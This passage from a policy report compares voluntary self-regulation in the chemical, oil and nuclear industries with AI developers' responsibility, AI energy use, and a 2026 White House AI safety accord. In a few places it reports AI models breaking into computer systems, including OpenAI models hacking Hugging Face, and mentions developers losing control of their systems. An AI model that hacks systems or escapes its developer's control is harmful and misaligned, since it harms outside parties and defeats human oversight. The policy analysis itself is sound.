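Responsible Care did better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 chemical plants over the same 14 years and found that the programme improved members' safety. This makes sense if companies keep the promises that also protect their own interests. An explosion can destroy a company's plant and injure its staff, and reporters will probably cover it, whereas routine emissions mostly harm people living nearby.

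The association responded to criticism by tightening the programme. In 2002 it told the Duke Chronicle that it had replaced its old codes with a modernised management system. From 2005, members had to be certified by an outside auditor. According to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a federal government report credited King and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve the programme.

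The audits have had no measurable effect on pollution. *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It found no statistically discernible effect on emissions under any of several sets of assumptions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) used the same approach with 1,136 facilities and found no significant average effect on the probability or severity of accidents.

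Outside checks may still be useful despite these results. An auditor can only check a company against the programme's requirements, and the original codes did not specify a level of emissions. If a later requirement is similarly loose, a company can keep excellent records, pass the audit and pollute as much as before.

### US government programmes

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched its voluntary 33/50 programme in 1991. It asked companies to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 per cent by 1992 and by 50 per cent by 1995. The EPA measured progress from 1988, so cuts that companies had made before the programme began counted towards its goals.

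Researchers disagree about whether the programme worked. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon (1999) found that participants reduced their releases by more than non-participants, though by less than the programme's overall goals. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) found little evidence that participation caused the reductions. In a 2013 review of the wider literature, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado report that some researchers argue that voluntary programmes are quite effective, while others argue "with equal conviction" that they are ineffective or even counterproductive.

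Researchers disagree less about what happens when companies choose which emissions to report. The US Department of Energy ran a voluntary registry where companies could record their cuts in greenhouse gases. Thomas Lyon and Eun-Hee Kim found in 2011 that electric utilities in the registry reported reductions while their total emissions rose, and that utilities outside the registry reduced their emissions.

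Governments can put more pressure on companies than these American programmes did. Vidovic and Khanna describe a Mexican programme in which a company with a "clean" certificate can in effect delay inspections and possible fines. Regulators in Japan and Europe can threaten stricter rules if companies don't join a voluntary scheme. Such a threat makes the scheme harder to evaluate, because companies outside it may also clean up to avoid the new rules. Members and non-members could then improve at the same rate even if the threat was working well.

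### Climate targets that ended in 2020

Companies now make voluntary climate promises on a much larger scale. In *Emission Impossible*, Jones (2026) reports that 84 per cent of the large US companies in the S&P 500 index disclosed a climate target in 2025, and warns that many of these targets are at risk.

The best evidence on whether companies keep such targets comes from an earlier group of 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020. Lu and two colleagues (2025) examined these targets in *Nature Climate Change*, using data the companies had given to CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental disclosures. They counted a target as having "disappeared" if the company stopped reporting on it or moved it to a later year.

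| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Missed the target | 88 | 8.5% |
| Target disappeared | 320 | 30.7% |

Finnair shows how a company can replace a target when it comes due. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), the airline promised in 2017 to cut its emissions, relative to how much it flies, by about 17 per cent between 2013 and 2020. In 2020, its financial statements left out that target and included two new ones, for 2025 and 2045.

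Lu and her colleagues had enough data to check 117 of the 320 companies whose targets had disappeared, and 63 per cent of those 117 would have missed their targets. If the same share applied to all 320, the total missing their targets would be about 290 of the 1,041 companies, or 28 per cent. Most companies would still have met their targets, a better record than critics of corporate promises might expect.

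But some companies may have chosen goals they already expected to reach, and in 2020 the pandemic made targets for total emissions easier to meet. Research by Callery and Kim, summarised in slides from the University of California, Santa Barbara, found that companies are promising larger total cuts but allowing themselves more time, and that the promised cut per year has shrunk. More than half of disclosed targets also change from one year to the next.

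Lu and her colleagues found that companies got better press coverage and higher environmental ratings when they announced their 2020 targets. Companies that missed their targets saw no significant change in share prices, press coverage, ratings or shareholder proposals about the environment. The researchers found media coverage of only three of the 88 failures.

Admitting failure may do a company more harm. Of the 78 reports the researchers read from companies that had missed their targets, only 26 acknowledged it, according to Trellis' *The consequences of missing emissions targets?*. FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear admitted it plainly, and all three got bad press. FedEx and Kraft Heinz shares then fell relative to the market, and both companies later faced environmental proposals from shareholders. Three cases prove little, and shares fall for many reasons, but these cases suggest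 that companies have good reason to keep quiet about missed targets.

### Oil companies retreat

Oil companies have openly dropped some of their most ambitious pledges. In 2020 BP pledged to cut its oil and gas output by 40 per cent by 2030. It reduced the target to 25 per cent in 2023, and in 2025 it replaced the cut with a plan to produce 2.3 to 2.5 million barrels a day in 2030, compared with 2.36 million in 2024, according to World Energy Data's *BP drops climate targets in pivot back to oil and gas*. It also cut planned spending on its transition businesses by more than $5 billion a year, to between $1.5 billion and $2 billion.

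Investors pushed BP both toward and away from its climate pledge. Activists told Fortune (2023) that climate resolutions from shareholders had prompted oil companies to set targets, because the companies feared alienating investors. When BP first weakened its pledge, its chief executive, Bernard Looney, cited the war in Ukraine and rising inflation. By 2025 other activist shareholders were making the pledge expensive to keep by pressing for higher returns, and S&P Global's *Fuel for Thought* (2025) describes that pressure as intense.

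Shell also retreated from its emissions targets in March 2024, as Gabbatiss (2024) reported in *Shell abandons 2035 emissions target and weakens 2030 goal*. Two years later, TotalEnergies said it would have to reassess its ambition to be carbon neutral by 2050 because success depends on "technical innovation, public policies and consumer choices" (Crellin and Nasralla, *TotalEnergies to Review 2050 Net-Zero Targets as Energy Transition Slows*). It kept its limit of 400 million tonnes of emissions a year until 2030, but it was already emitting less than that, at 368 million tonnes.

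The evidence on spending is mixed. IANS's *Oil majors reduce low‑carbon spending to invest in hydrocarbons* (2026) reports that seven large oil companies cut their low-carbon spending from about $24 billion in 2024 to $8.3 billion in 2025. But *Выбросы на ветер* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant about a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), UN bodies and the Environmental Defense Fund, gives a rise from $24 billion in 2023 to $39 billion in 2025. The larger figure covers a wider group of companies and includes money for reducing emissions from their own oil and gas operations. It also covers only companies that agreed to disclose their budgets, which may be those with favourable figures to report.

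That report assessed 113 companies on their openness and readiness to cut emissions, and their average score rose only from 9 to 10 out of 25. It also compared companies' own figures for flaring, the burning of unwanted gas at oil wells, with the World Bank's satellite measurements. The companies reported burning nearly 26 billion cubic metres in 2025, while the satellites measured 87 billion for the same group. Companies may count jointly owned sites differently, but that seems unlikely to explain a threefold gap.

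Oil and gas companies have made more pledges to cut flaring, but total flaring has not fallen. Under a voluntary charter launched at the 2023 UN climate conference, 57 companies aim to end routine flaring by 2030, and 42 now have plans to do it. Global flaring still rose in 2025 for the third consecutive year, to 167 billion cubic metres, according to The Rio Times' *Nigerian Oil Firms Back 2030 Flaring Pledge* (2026). The newspaper cites Kazakhstan, which has cut its flaring by 87 per cent since 2012, as an example of firm policy.

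Promises to bring methane emissions close to zero covered 20 per cent of world oil and gas output in 2021 and more than half by 2026 (Gas Outlook, 2026). But the IEA's *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025* found that rising production had offset a drop in emissions per unit of oil and gas. Without that drop, total emissions would presumably have grown.

Outside the oil industry, companies are mostly keeping their long-term targets. Net Zero Climate's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) found that the number of net-zero targets was still growing and that rollbacks were the exception. But most of these targets aren't due for decades, so companies haven't yet had to pay for the hardest cuts.

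### The nuclear industry's mutual inspections

US nuclear companies built a much tougher system of self-regulation after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year, as a panel set up by President Carter had recommended. Every US utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to it.

INPO sends teams, which include experienced staff from other companies' plants, to inspect each plant and give it a numerical grade for how well it runs. The reports are confidential, but according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington research organisation, INPO can take its complaints to a company's board, its pressure can lead to new leadership or a shutdown, and its ratings affect insurance. Ellis, a former head of INPO, also lists insurance rates and pressure from other companies among the reasons it works.

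The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs this system with its power to close an unsafe plant, whether or not INPO agrees. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice shown the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown. INPO can therefore make a credible threat without any legal power of its own. Government regulation also limited competition between nuclear companies, so a company that spent more on safety was less likely to lose customers to a careless rival.

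An accident at any nuclear plant can turn the public against every nuclear company. US law also makes nuclear operators contribute to compensation after a major accident at another company's plant. The blogger Devanney argues that this made them each other's insurers and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

NRC chair Ho Nieh credits INPO with today's high safety standards and calls its inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) also cites a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelling study, which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. An INPO executive puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million, so safety often paid for itself.

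But the evidence for INPO is weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care. Every utility joined, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with. Serious nuclear accidents are also so rare that their absence is weak evidence that any one safety measure works. The government tightened its own rules and enforcement after Three Mile Island, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes, and that may explain part of the improvement.

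INPO's influence over the industry may be weakening. Only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. One of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully without knowing how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. Most newcomers have never built a reactor, so they haven't seen the savings that persuade established operators to put up with the inspections.

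### What separates success from failure?

The cases differ in five conditions that could make a voluntary promise hold.

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Company climate targets for 2020 | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable target | No required cut | Yes, but chosen by the company | Graded performance |
| Outside check | None on the codes | Limited | Inspectors from INPO and other companies |
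| Sanction | Expulsion, never used | Almost none | Insurance costs, pressure on managers, possible shutdown |
| Credible threat of law | Some | Weak in most countries | A regulator that can close plants |
| Shared damage | Yes, to reputation | Little | Yes, to reputation and finances |

Damage to an industry's shared reputation can persuade companies to start a programme without making the programme effective. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe. But an industry worried about its reputation can try to improve public opinion instead of reducing pollution. King and Lenox contrast such an industry with a fishing community, whose members lose their own catch if they overfish and can't fix that with advertising.

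Measurement is also not enough by itself. Companies had numerical targets for 2020, and satellites can detect gas flares that companies don't report, but neither penalizes a company that falls short. Measurement does make penalties possible. King and Lenox could evaluate Responsible Care only because US law already required factories to report their toxic emissions, and they warn that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

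Trade associations are badly placed to impose sanctions. Competition law limits how far rivals can punish one another, and a company might use a penalty to hurt a competitor rather than to protect the public. King and Lenox therefore propose that sanctions be imposed by "informed outsiders", people who are independent of the industry but can see what its members are doing. These outsiders could come from a regulator, a certification body, the press or a campaign group.

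With so few cases, nobody can say exactly how much each condition contributes. Sanctions and a credible threat of law seem most likely to be essential, because INPO had both and the weaker programmes mostly lacked them. After BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered recommending a body like INPO for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, told Claims Journal (2010) that any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation.

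## How far does the comparison between AI developers and carbon emitters hold?

The comparison is strongest on how people talk about responsibility, because in both industries a focus on individual consumers can draw attention away from the companies whose decisions affect all of them. It is weaker on the harms, which are more varied in AI and much harder to measure. Several of the differences still support holding AI developers responsible, mainly because a developer can change its product for every customer at once. The comparison is literal for AI's electricity use, which produces carbon emissions, but AI companies have mostly told users not to worry about it, whereas BP told consumers to calculate their own emissions.

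### The argument and its variants

Maitra and colleagues argue that public debate increasingly treats the harms of AI as a matter of personal conduct. Fans criticised Taylor Swift over the alleged use of AI in a music video, much as critics had called the climate activist Greta Thunberg a hypocrite for using plastic bottles. Coworkers shame one another for using chatbots, and nearly half of US workers say they hide their use to avoid judgement. But companies design their products to encourage this use. A chatbot that ends its answers by suggesting another question leads people to use more electricity, even when they mean to be careful.

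Maitra and colleagues also think this focus makes reform less likely. Public attention is limited, so debating whether students are cheating leaves less of it for debating what companies should have to do. This is the weaker part of their case because it relies on studies of the climate debate, where experiments have produced conflicting results.

Not all users accept the blame, either. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) asked people who was responsible when a chatbot manipulated them, for example through flattery. Many held the company responsible, while others blamed the model or the user, and disclaimers added to the confusion. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of disputes over AI systems, found that companies sometimes present themselves as mere providers of tools, as an oil company might. Some also portray the AI as accountable for its own output, which oil companies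 can't do with petrol because people don't think it makes decisions.

*The Fossil Fuels Playbook for Big Tech* (Kherroubi Garcia, 2026) compares how the fossil fuel and technology industries influence research, films, language and legislation. For example, a Google manager once told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone", and "the cloud" makes data centres sound harmless, as "natural gas" does for methane. These parallels are real, but many large industries protect their reputations in this way, and the parallels are little help in deciding who should answer for a particular harm.

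Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* instead compares the dangers of AI and climate change, and calls AI "climate change on steroids". It argues that both could do global and irreversible damage, so even a small chance of catastrophe justifies strong policy. This argument for regulation does not depend on whether companies have blamed consumers.

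### Comparing the two industries

| Point | Carbon emitters | AI developers | Case for holding the developer responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who profits | Producers, while consumers get energy | Developers hope to, while users get a useful tool | About as strong as for oil |
| Who is harmed | Mostly people other than the buyer, many not yet born | Sometimes the user, sometimes outsiders | Strongest for outsiders |
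| Who controls the design | Nobody can take the carbon out of petrol | The developer can retrain the model | Stronger |
| Changes after sale | Impossible once the fuel has burnt | Possible for any model the developer runs itself | Stronger |
| What the public is told | Years of doubt about the science | Frequent warnings from company leaders | Stronger on knowledge, weaker on deception |
| What outsiders can measure | Tonnes of carbon dioxide | No agreed unit of risk | Weaker for dividing blame, stronger for demanding disclosure |
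| Number of producers | About a hundred supply most of the fuel | A few build the leading models | Stronger |
| How the harm arises | Gradually, through ordinary use | Through flaws, misuse and accidents | Depends on the harm |

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI companies keep large private gains without paying the full costs to society. In this respect, they resemble carbon emitters. Resources points out that most major AI companies don't yet make a profit, which affects how much compensation they could pay but not whether they caused the harm.

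The most important difference is that AI developers have more control over the harm their products cause after sale. A barrel of oil releases roughly the same carbon dioxide whichever company sells it, so a producer can reduce its customers' emissions only by selling less or selling something else. An AI developer can correct a dangerous answer about medicines in every app that uses its model, and go on selling the model. A duty to reduce harm from customers' use therefore costs an AI developer far less than it costs an oil company. However, the developer can't correct copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

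The small number of leading developers also strengthens the case for regulation, because a regulator has fewer companies to watch and each company's decisions affect more people. Having few developers doesn't remove the collective action problem, though, since even two rivals can face one.

### Warnings instead of denial

Geoffrey Supran, who studied ExxonMobil's advertising, told US senators that the fossil fuel industry had "deliberately denied Americans and Congress their right to be accurately informed" (Senate Budget Committee, *Denial, Disinformation, and Doublespeak*, 2024). It would be hard to say the same of the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who regularly warn that AI could be catastrophic. *Resources* adds that AI companies have for years pushed the federal government to reduce the risks, partly because they can't otherwise deliver the returns their investors expect.

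A company that has warned of a danger can't claim it didn't foresee it, so developers' warnings strengthen the case that they should act, but weaken any claim that they tricked the public. A developer could use the cigarette makers' defence that customers knowingly accepted the risk, though not against people who never used the product. Warnings can also help sales, because developers often benefit from claiming that their models are more powerful than others, as *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* notes.

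General warnings about future AI also differ from specific information about a model on sale today. A test like the one researchers applied to ExxonMobil would compare a developer's internal safety results for a model with its published report on that model. Outsiders can rarely make that comparison, so the public warnings don't show whether developers are open about their own products.

### Why there is no tonne of AI risk

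A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whoever releases it, so researchers can calculate a company's share of total emissions and a government can tax each tonne. AI harms have no common unit that would let anyone add a biased loan decision to a small chance that a model helps someone make a weapon, so a claim that one developer is responsible for 20 per cent of AI risk would be close to meaningless.

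This is a reason not to divide the blame by market share, but it makes disclosure more important, because outsiders can't estimate the risks from a company's sales as they can estimate emissions from barrels of oil. *Unmitigated?* (2026) found that 32 per cent of the world's 100 largest companies, and an estimated 62 per cent of the largest 1,000, did not publicly acknowledge any AI risks. The companies that experts considered most responsible for addressing a risk were no more likely than others to mention it. The paper compares AI reporting now to climate reporting before common standards existed, and predicts that it will improve in the same way, through measurement, then a shared framework, then legal requirements. That may be optimistic, since climate reporting had a unit of measurement from the start.

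### Flaws, misuse and accidents

Climate change comes from people using fuel as the seller intended. Some AI harms are similar, as when a chatbot answers a customer's ordinary question with wrong medical advice. The comparison supports the critics most in these cases, because the user has done nothing wrong. Such harms may also be easier to trace than a flood or a heatwave, since there is often a record of which model gave which answer.

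Deliberate misuse of AI differs from everyday carbon emissions. A parent who drives to school doesn't mean to harm the climate, while a man who uses a chatbot to stalk someone knows what he is doing. The user's intent reduces the developer's responsibility but doesn't always remove it. Maitra and colleagues accept that users bear some responsibility, but argue that isolated cases of misuse don't justify companies relaxing their safety measures.

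Some accidents involve no customer. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, there was no member of the public to blame. The closest equivalent for an oil company is an explosion at its own refinery, for which nobody would hold drivers responsible. Many of the gravest predictions about AI also involve a developer losing control of its own system, so the argument about blaming consumers is least relevant to the largest risks.

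Writers disagree about whether timing makes climate change or AI harder to govern. Ojanen (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Governance Problems*, compares the two on eight attributes and suggests that climate change may be harder, because it sets the interests of present and future generations against each other more clearly. act65 (2025), in the blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change*, takes the opposite view, arguing that climate cooperation becomes easier as the damage becomes visible, but that a race to build AI with human-level abilities may not leave time for that. *Governing the Unprecedented* argues that even the best comparative studies underestimate how quickly AI risks are developing, and calls for licensing before release.

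These views are less opposed than they look. Ojanen also recommends precautions, because both problems could cause irreversible changes. If an AI disaster could be sudden and irreversible, making the developer pay afterwards would do little good, so there is a stronger case for duties that apply before release.

### How much energy does a query use?

AI's electricity use is a direct counterpart to the carbon footprint. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the environmental risk as cumulative, with no single triggering event, and as falling partly on people outside the industry. Data centres use around 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). Knowable Magazine's *Four ways to reduce energy use with AI chatbots* reports that their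 electricity use grew by 17 per cent in 2025. AI accounts for only part of that use, and Gartner, a research firm, expects servers built for AI to consume 31 per cent of data-centre electricity in 2026.

Companies have preferred to discuss the energy used by single queries. In June 2025 Sam Altman wrote that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, about what an oven uses in a little over a second. He did not explain how OpenAI had calculated this. Google followed with a detailed study that put its median text prompt at 0.24 watt-hours. Mytton explains in *Energy use of AI inference* that these figures are hard to compare because they measure different workloads and count different parts of the system.

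*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them so that they all count the servers and the buildings that house them.

| Task | Central estimate (watt-hours) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 |
| Answer from a model that reasons at length | 4.7 | 1.1–34 |
| Short video | 124 | 4.3–944 |
| One task given to an AI agent | 150 | 60–290 |

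The energy figure for short chat answers is fairly reliable, since five independent estimates for standard services agree within a factor of 1.8. The figure for agents, which carry out a task in many steps, comes from one heavy user. Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist, logged eight weeks of his own use for Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model and used about 170 kilowatt-hours, or about 150 watt-hours per prompt. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports a higher laboratory measurement of about 830 watt-hours for one software task, but the researchers ran one agent at a time, whereas commercial services save energy by handling many requests together.

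The median energy per answer can stay low even when a few answers use most of the energy. Suppose 90 out of 100 answers are short and use 0.34 watt-hours each, while ten are reasoning answers that use 4.7 each. The median is still 0.34, but the total is 78 watt-hours instead of the 34 that 100 short answers would use, and the ten reasoning answers use 60 per cent of it. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues similarly found, in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, that total energy use can more than double if a tenth of queries need long reasoning.

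In *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact*, Joshi mainly objects that Google published a figure for a single query when it could have published the average or the total, and that it left out images and video. Joshi calls the focus on single queries the "weird flipped cousin" of the oil industry's carbon footprint message. BP invited people to worry about their own emissions and AI companies assure people that theirs are tiny, but both leave out the company's total.

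### Do people blame users for AI's energy use?

Some coverage of AI's environmental impact places responsibility on individual users, though less than Maitra and colleagues imply. ABC News' wire story *AI is an energy and water hog* (2026) tells readers that "every online query is increasing our environmental footprint" and offers advice on what they can do. Innes (2026), in *Should we worry about the environmental impact of our own use*, lists several guides to more responsible prompting. But Joshi had not found one environmental organisation that scolded people for using ChatGPT, and Pixel Envy's *The Carbon Footprint Sham* observes that most articles on the subject avoid blaming individuals.

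Microsoft has come closer to the oil companies' language. *AI Greenwashing?* (Potasznik, 2026) quotes the company's web page on water, which attributes rising demand to a growing global population and describes organisations as "partially responsible" for managing fresh water. Microsoft's water withdrawals rose by more than 60 per cent between 2020 and 2023. But the company has also publicly accepted some responsibility. Its vice chair, Brad Smith, has argued that technology companies should pay their own way so that households don't face higher electricity bills.

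It is largely true that using chatbots adds little to emissions. Masley, in *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, calculates that an average prompt causes less than 1/150,000th of an average American's daily emissions. Innes replies that billions of prompts are not negligible, even if one is, and estimates that ChatGPT's text traffic uses about 600 megawatt-hours a day. Over a year, that is about 0.04 per cent of the electricity that Gartner expects data centres to use in 2026. The total for simple chat is therefore small too, which fits Masley's argument in *For the climate, little things don't add up* that a tiny share of one person's emissions remains a tiny share of the world's.

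Heavier use of AI takes much more energy. Bahi imagines a person who gets 20 short answers and three reasoning answers in a day, asks about one long document, makes two images and gives an agent one task. This takes 176 watt-hours, 85 per cent of it for the agent. A billion people doing this every day would use 64 terawatt-hours a year, about 11 per cent of expected data-centre consumption in 2026. Hausfather estimates that a year of his own use would cause about 370 kilograms of carbon dioxide emissions, or 2 per cent of an average American's greenhouse gas emissions. That is no longer negligible, but it is about half the emissions from one return flight between San Francisco and New York.

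### Should users share the burden?

Computer Weekly's *The digital diet and the growing cost of AI energy use* (2026) makes the best case for sharing the environmental cost of AI between providers and users. If providers carry all of it, users have no reason to change their habits, which the article calls a moral hazard. It proposes that providers pay for the power grid, businesses choose smaller models, and consumers see a live meter that warns them before they generate content such as high-resolution video.

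This argument is persuasive when the service is free or has a flat monthly fee, because another video costs the user nothing extra. It is less persuasive for businesses that pay by use, since a provider that bears the full cost can include it in the price. The article also repeats an old claim that a chatbot query uses ten times as much energy as a web search. In 2009, Google estimated that a search used 0.3 watt-hours, about as much as a short chat answer uses today.

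Users need information before they can choose well. Project Syndicate's *Why Frugal AI Alone Won’t Fix AI’s Energy Problem* argues that asking them to be frugal is counterproductive while providers disclose so little, and suggests efficiency labels like those on cars. Bahi found per-query disclosures from only Google, OpenAI and Mistral, and no measurements from any provider for its leading video models or agents. Business customers can at least ask suppliers for such information. In Kellogg Insight's *Should I Feel Guilty about Using AI?* (2025), Matthew Roling, who runs a climate centre at Northwestern University, recalls a video-game producer that chose its cloud supplier partly by the carbon intensity of its data centres.

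Providers can still do far more than users. A person who sends half as many prompts saves half the energy. Google says it cut the energy used by its median prompt 33-fold in a year, a 97 per cent saving that required no change from its customers. Hausfather estimates that running his agents on largely clean electricity would reduce their emissions by about 90 per cent, and he rejects both guilt and abstinence as answers. But greater efficiency hasn't reduced the industry's total energy use, because people and companies keep finding more uses for AI. Some of that growth comes from the companies' own decisions, such as Google's decision to add AI summaries to searches when users haven't asked for them.

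*The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) describes an "inaction triangle" in which citizens blame AI companies, the companies say they are only meeting customers' needs, and everyone has a good reason to wait for someone else to act. The way out is to ask what each party controls. A heavy user of agents can send simple tasks to a smaller model, but only the provider can publish the figures, improve the model, or decide whether a new data centre will run on gas.

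### What the comparison supports

The history of carbon emitters gives good reason to distrust a figure for one person's use when the company won't publish its total. It also shows that consumer demand doesn't excuse a producer that helps create that demand or withholds the information people need to choose differently. Both points apply directly to AI's energy use and reasonably well to flaws in models that people use as intended.

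The comparison can't show that AI developers have deceived the public as oil companies did. Showing that would take evidence about a particular company and a particular model. The comparison also doesn't excuse people who misuse AI on purpose, and it provides no way to divide AI risk among companies by market share.

The best argument for making developers responsible, that they can often prevent a harm most cheaply, doesn't need the comparison at all.

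## What would make a safety promise binding?

A safety promise binds a company when outsiders can detect a breach and make the company lose more from it than it gains. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 gives outsiders a bigger role than most earlier promises did, but it sets no penalty. California, New York and the European Union do set penalties, but these apply largely to safety frameworks that developers write themselves.

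### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord followed a series of incidents in which models broke into computer systems. Infosecurity Magazine mentions four cases that Anthropic reported, as well as disclosures by OpenAI and Meta.

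The news agency ANI quotes most of the text. Each company promised four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
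4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that governments might later turn the four steps into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the document "morally binding" and "almost like a Constitution", and said he might appoint a committee of about ten people to oversee it (Singh, 2026, *Trump, tech executives sign ‘morally binding’ AI document*).

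The accord had no deadlines until administration officials met the companies on 3 December, two months after the signing. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for their internal controls by 31 December. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date.

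AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* noted that companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Amodei, for example, had already promised to let outside evaluators into Anthropic.

### What does the accord require?

Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December, but it is much harder to judge whether its controls are "robust", the word the signatories chose. The accord sets no level of danger at which a company must delay a model, so in this respect it demands less than the Seoul commitments of 2024. A company must fix the problems its auditor finds, but the accord sets no deadline and doesn't stop the company from releasing the model in the meantime.

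The outside check improves on the White House commitments of 2023, which had nobody to monitor the signatories. But each company picks its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common, government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the auditor's findings.

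The White House also announced no way of enforcing the commitments, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In terms of the earlier worked example, auditors may raise the chance of detecting a breach, but this does little good while the penalty is close to zero.

The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, makes the best case for the accord. Developers can change their methods as models change and choose a knowledgeable auditor without waiting for the government to license one. An audit might reveal a weak process before anybody gets hurt. If something goes wrong, the records could help a court tell recklessness from an honest accident. Cato also thinks the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may be able to punish companies that break their promises, because the promises are public.

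Cato is also concerned that nobody has said who decides whether controls are robust, whether a good audit protects a company from prosecution, or what happens to a new developer that never signed. Smaller companies had no say in rules that may later apply to them. The government could also use the vagueness to punish a developer it dislikes, with little justification for the punishment. Cato cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a warning.

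Other critics think the whole approach is wrong. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", and Representative Yvette Clarke complained of "another closed-door meeting", as quoted by Common Dreams (2026). Before the signing, Tom Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, had stressed the need to ensure that developers make decisions in the public interest. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told AP that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord does little about that race, because it calls for each company to check its own work but doesn't assure any of them that the others will slow down too.

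A *New York Times* report, summarised by Duball, shows why the second layer could matter. OpenAI staff raised security concerns months before the company's models hacked Hugging Face, but executives wanted faster testing, and the proper security checks did not take place. An internal team would have helped only if it could overrule the executives. The companies promised to "empower" such a team but did not say what it could stop.

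Developers have kept signing promises since. In November OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral joined the French president's Paris Call for AI Safety, which includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms. The French group CeSIA said the call lacked a means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). In December several developers accepted ten "Dumfries House Principles", which grew out of a meeting that King Charles hosted in Scotland (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

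### When does a broken promise count as deception?

US law bans deceptive business practices, including deceptive promises to do things the law doesn't otherwise require. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

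Facebook's case shows how this works and how long it can take. In 2011 the FTC accused the company of telling users they could keep information private while repeatedly letting others see it. Facebook settled without paying a fine and accepted an order to stop misrepresenting its privacy practices. The FTC later found that Facebook had violated the order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion for the violation.

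Suppose a signatory of the White House accord tells customers that an independent auditor checks its safeguards, but it has never hired one. The FTC would have a fairly strong case, because the statement is false about what the company does now and a business choosing between suppliers might well rely on it. The case would be weaker if the company had an auditor but the controls it called "robust" failed anyway, because the FTC would have to show what a reasonable customer understood by that word.

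A promise to pause is even harder to enforce this way. A person who pays $20 a month for help with emails may not care whether the developer would stop training at some future threshold, so the promise may not be material. A company that announces a change of policy before acting on it also hasn't misled anyone who buys afterwards. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment would therefore be hard to challenge as deception.

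The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement under this part of the law. It has to obtain an order and then catch the company violating it. In 2021 the Supreme Court also removed one of the FTC's main ways of getting money back for consumers. State attorneys general enforce their own consumer laws, some with penalties for a first violation, so they may be more of a threat to a developer than the FTC.

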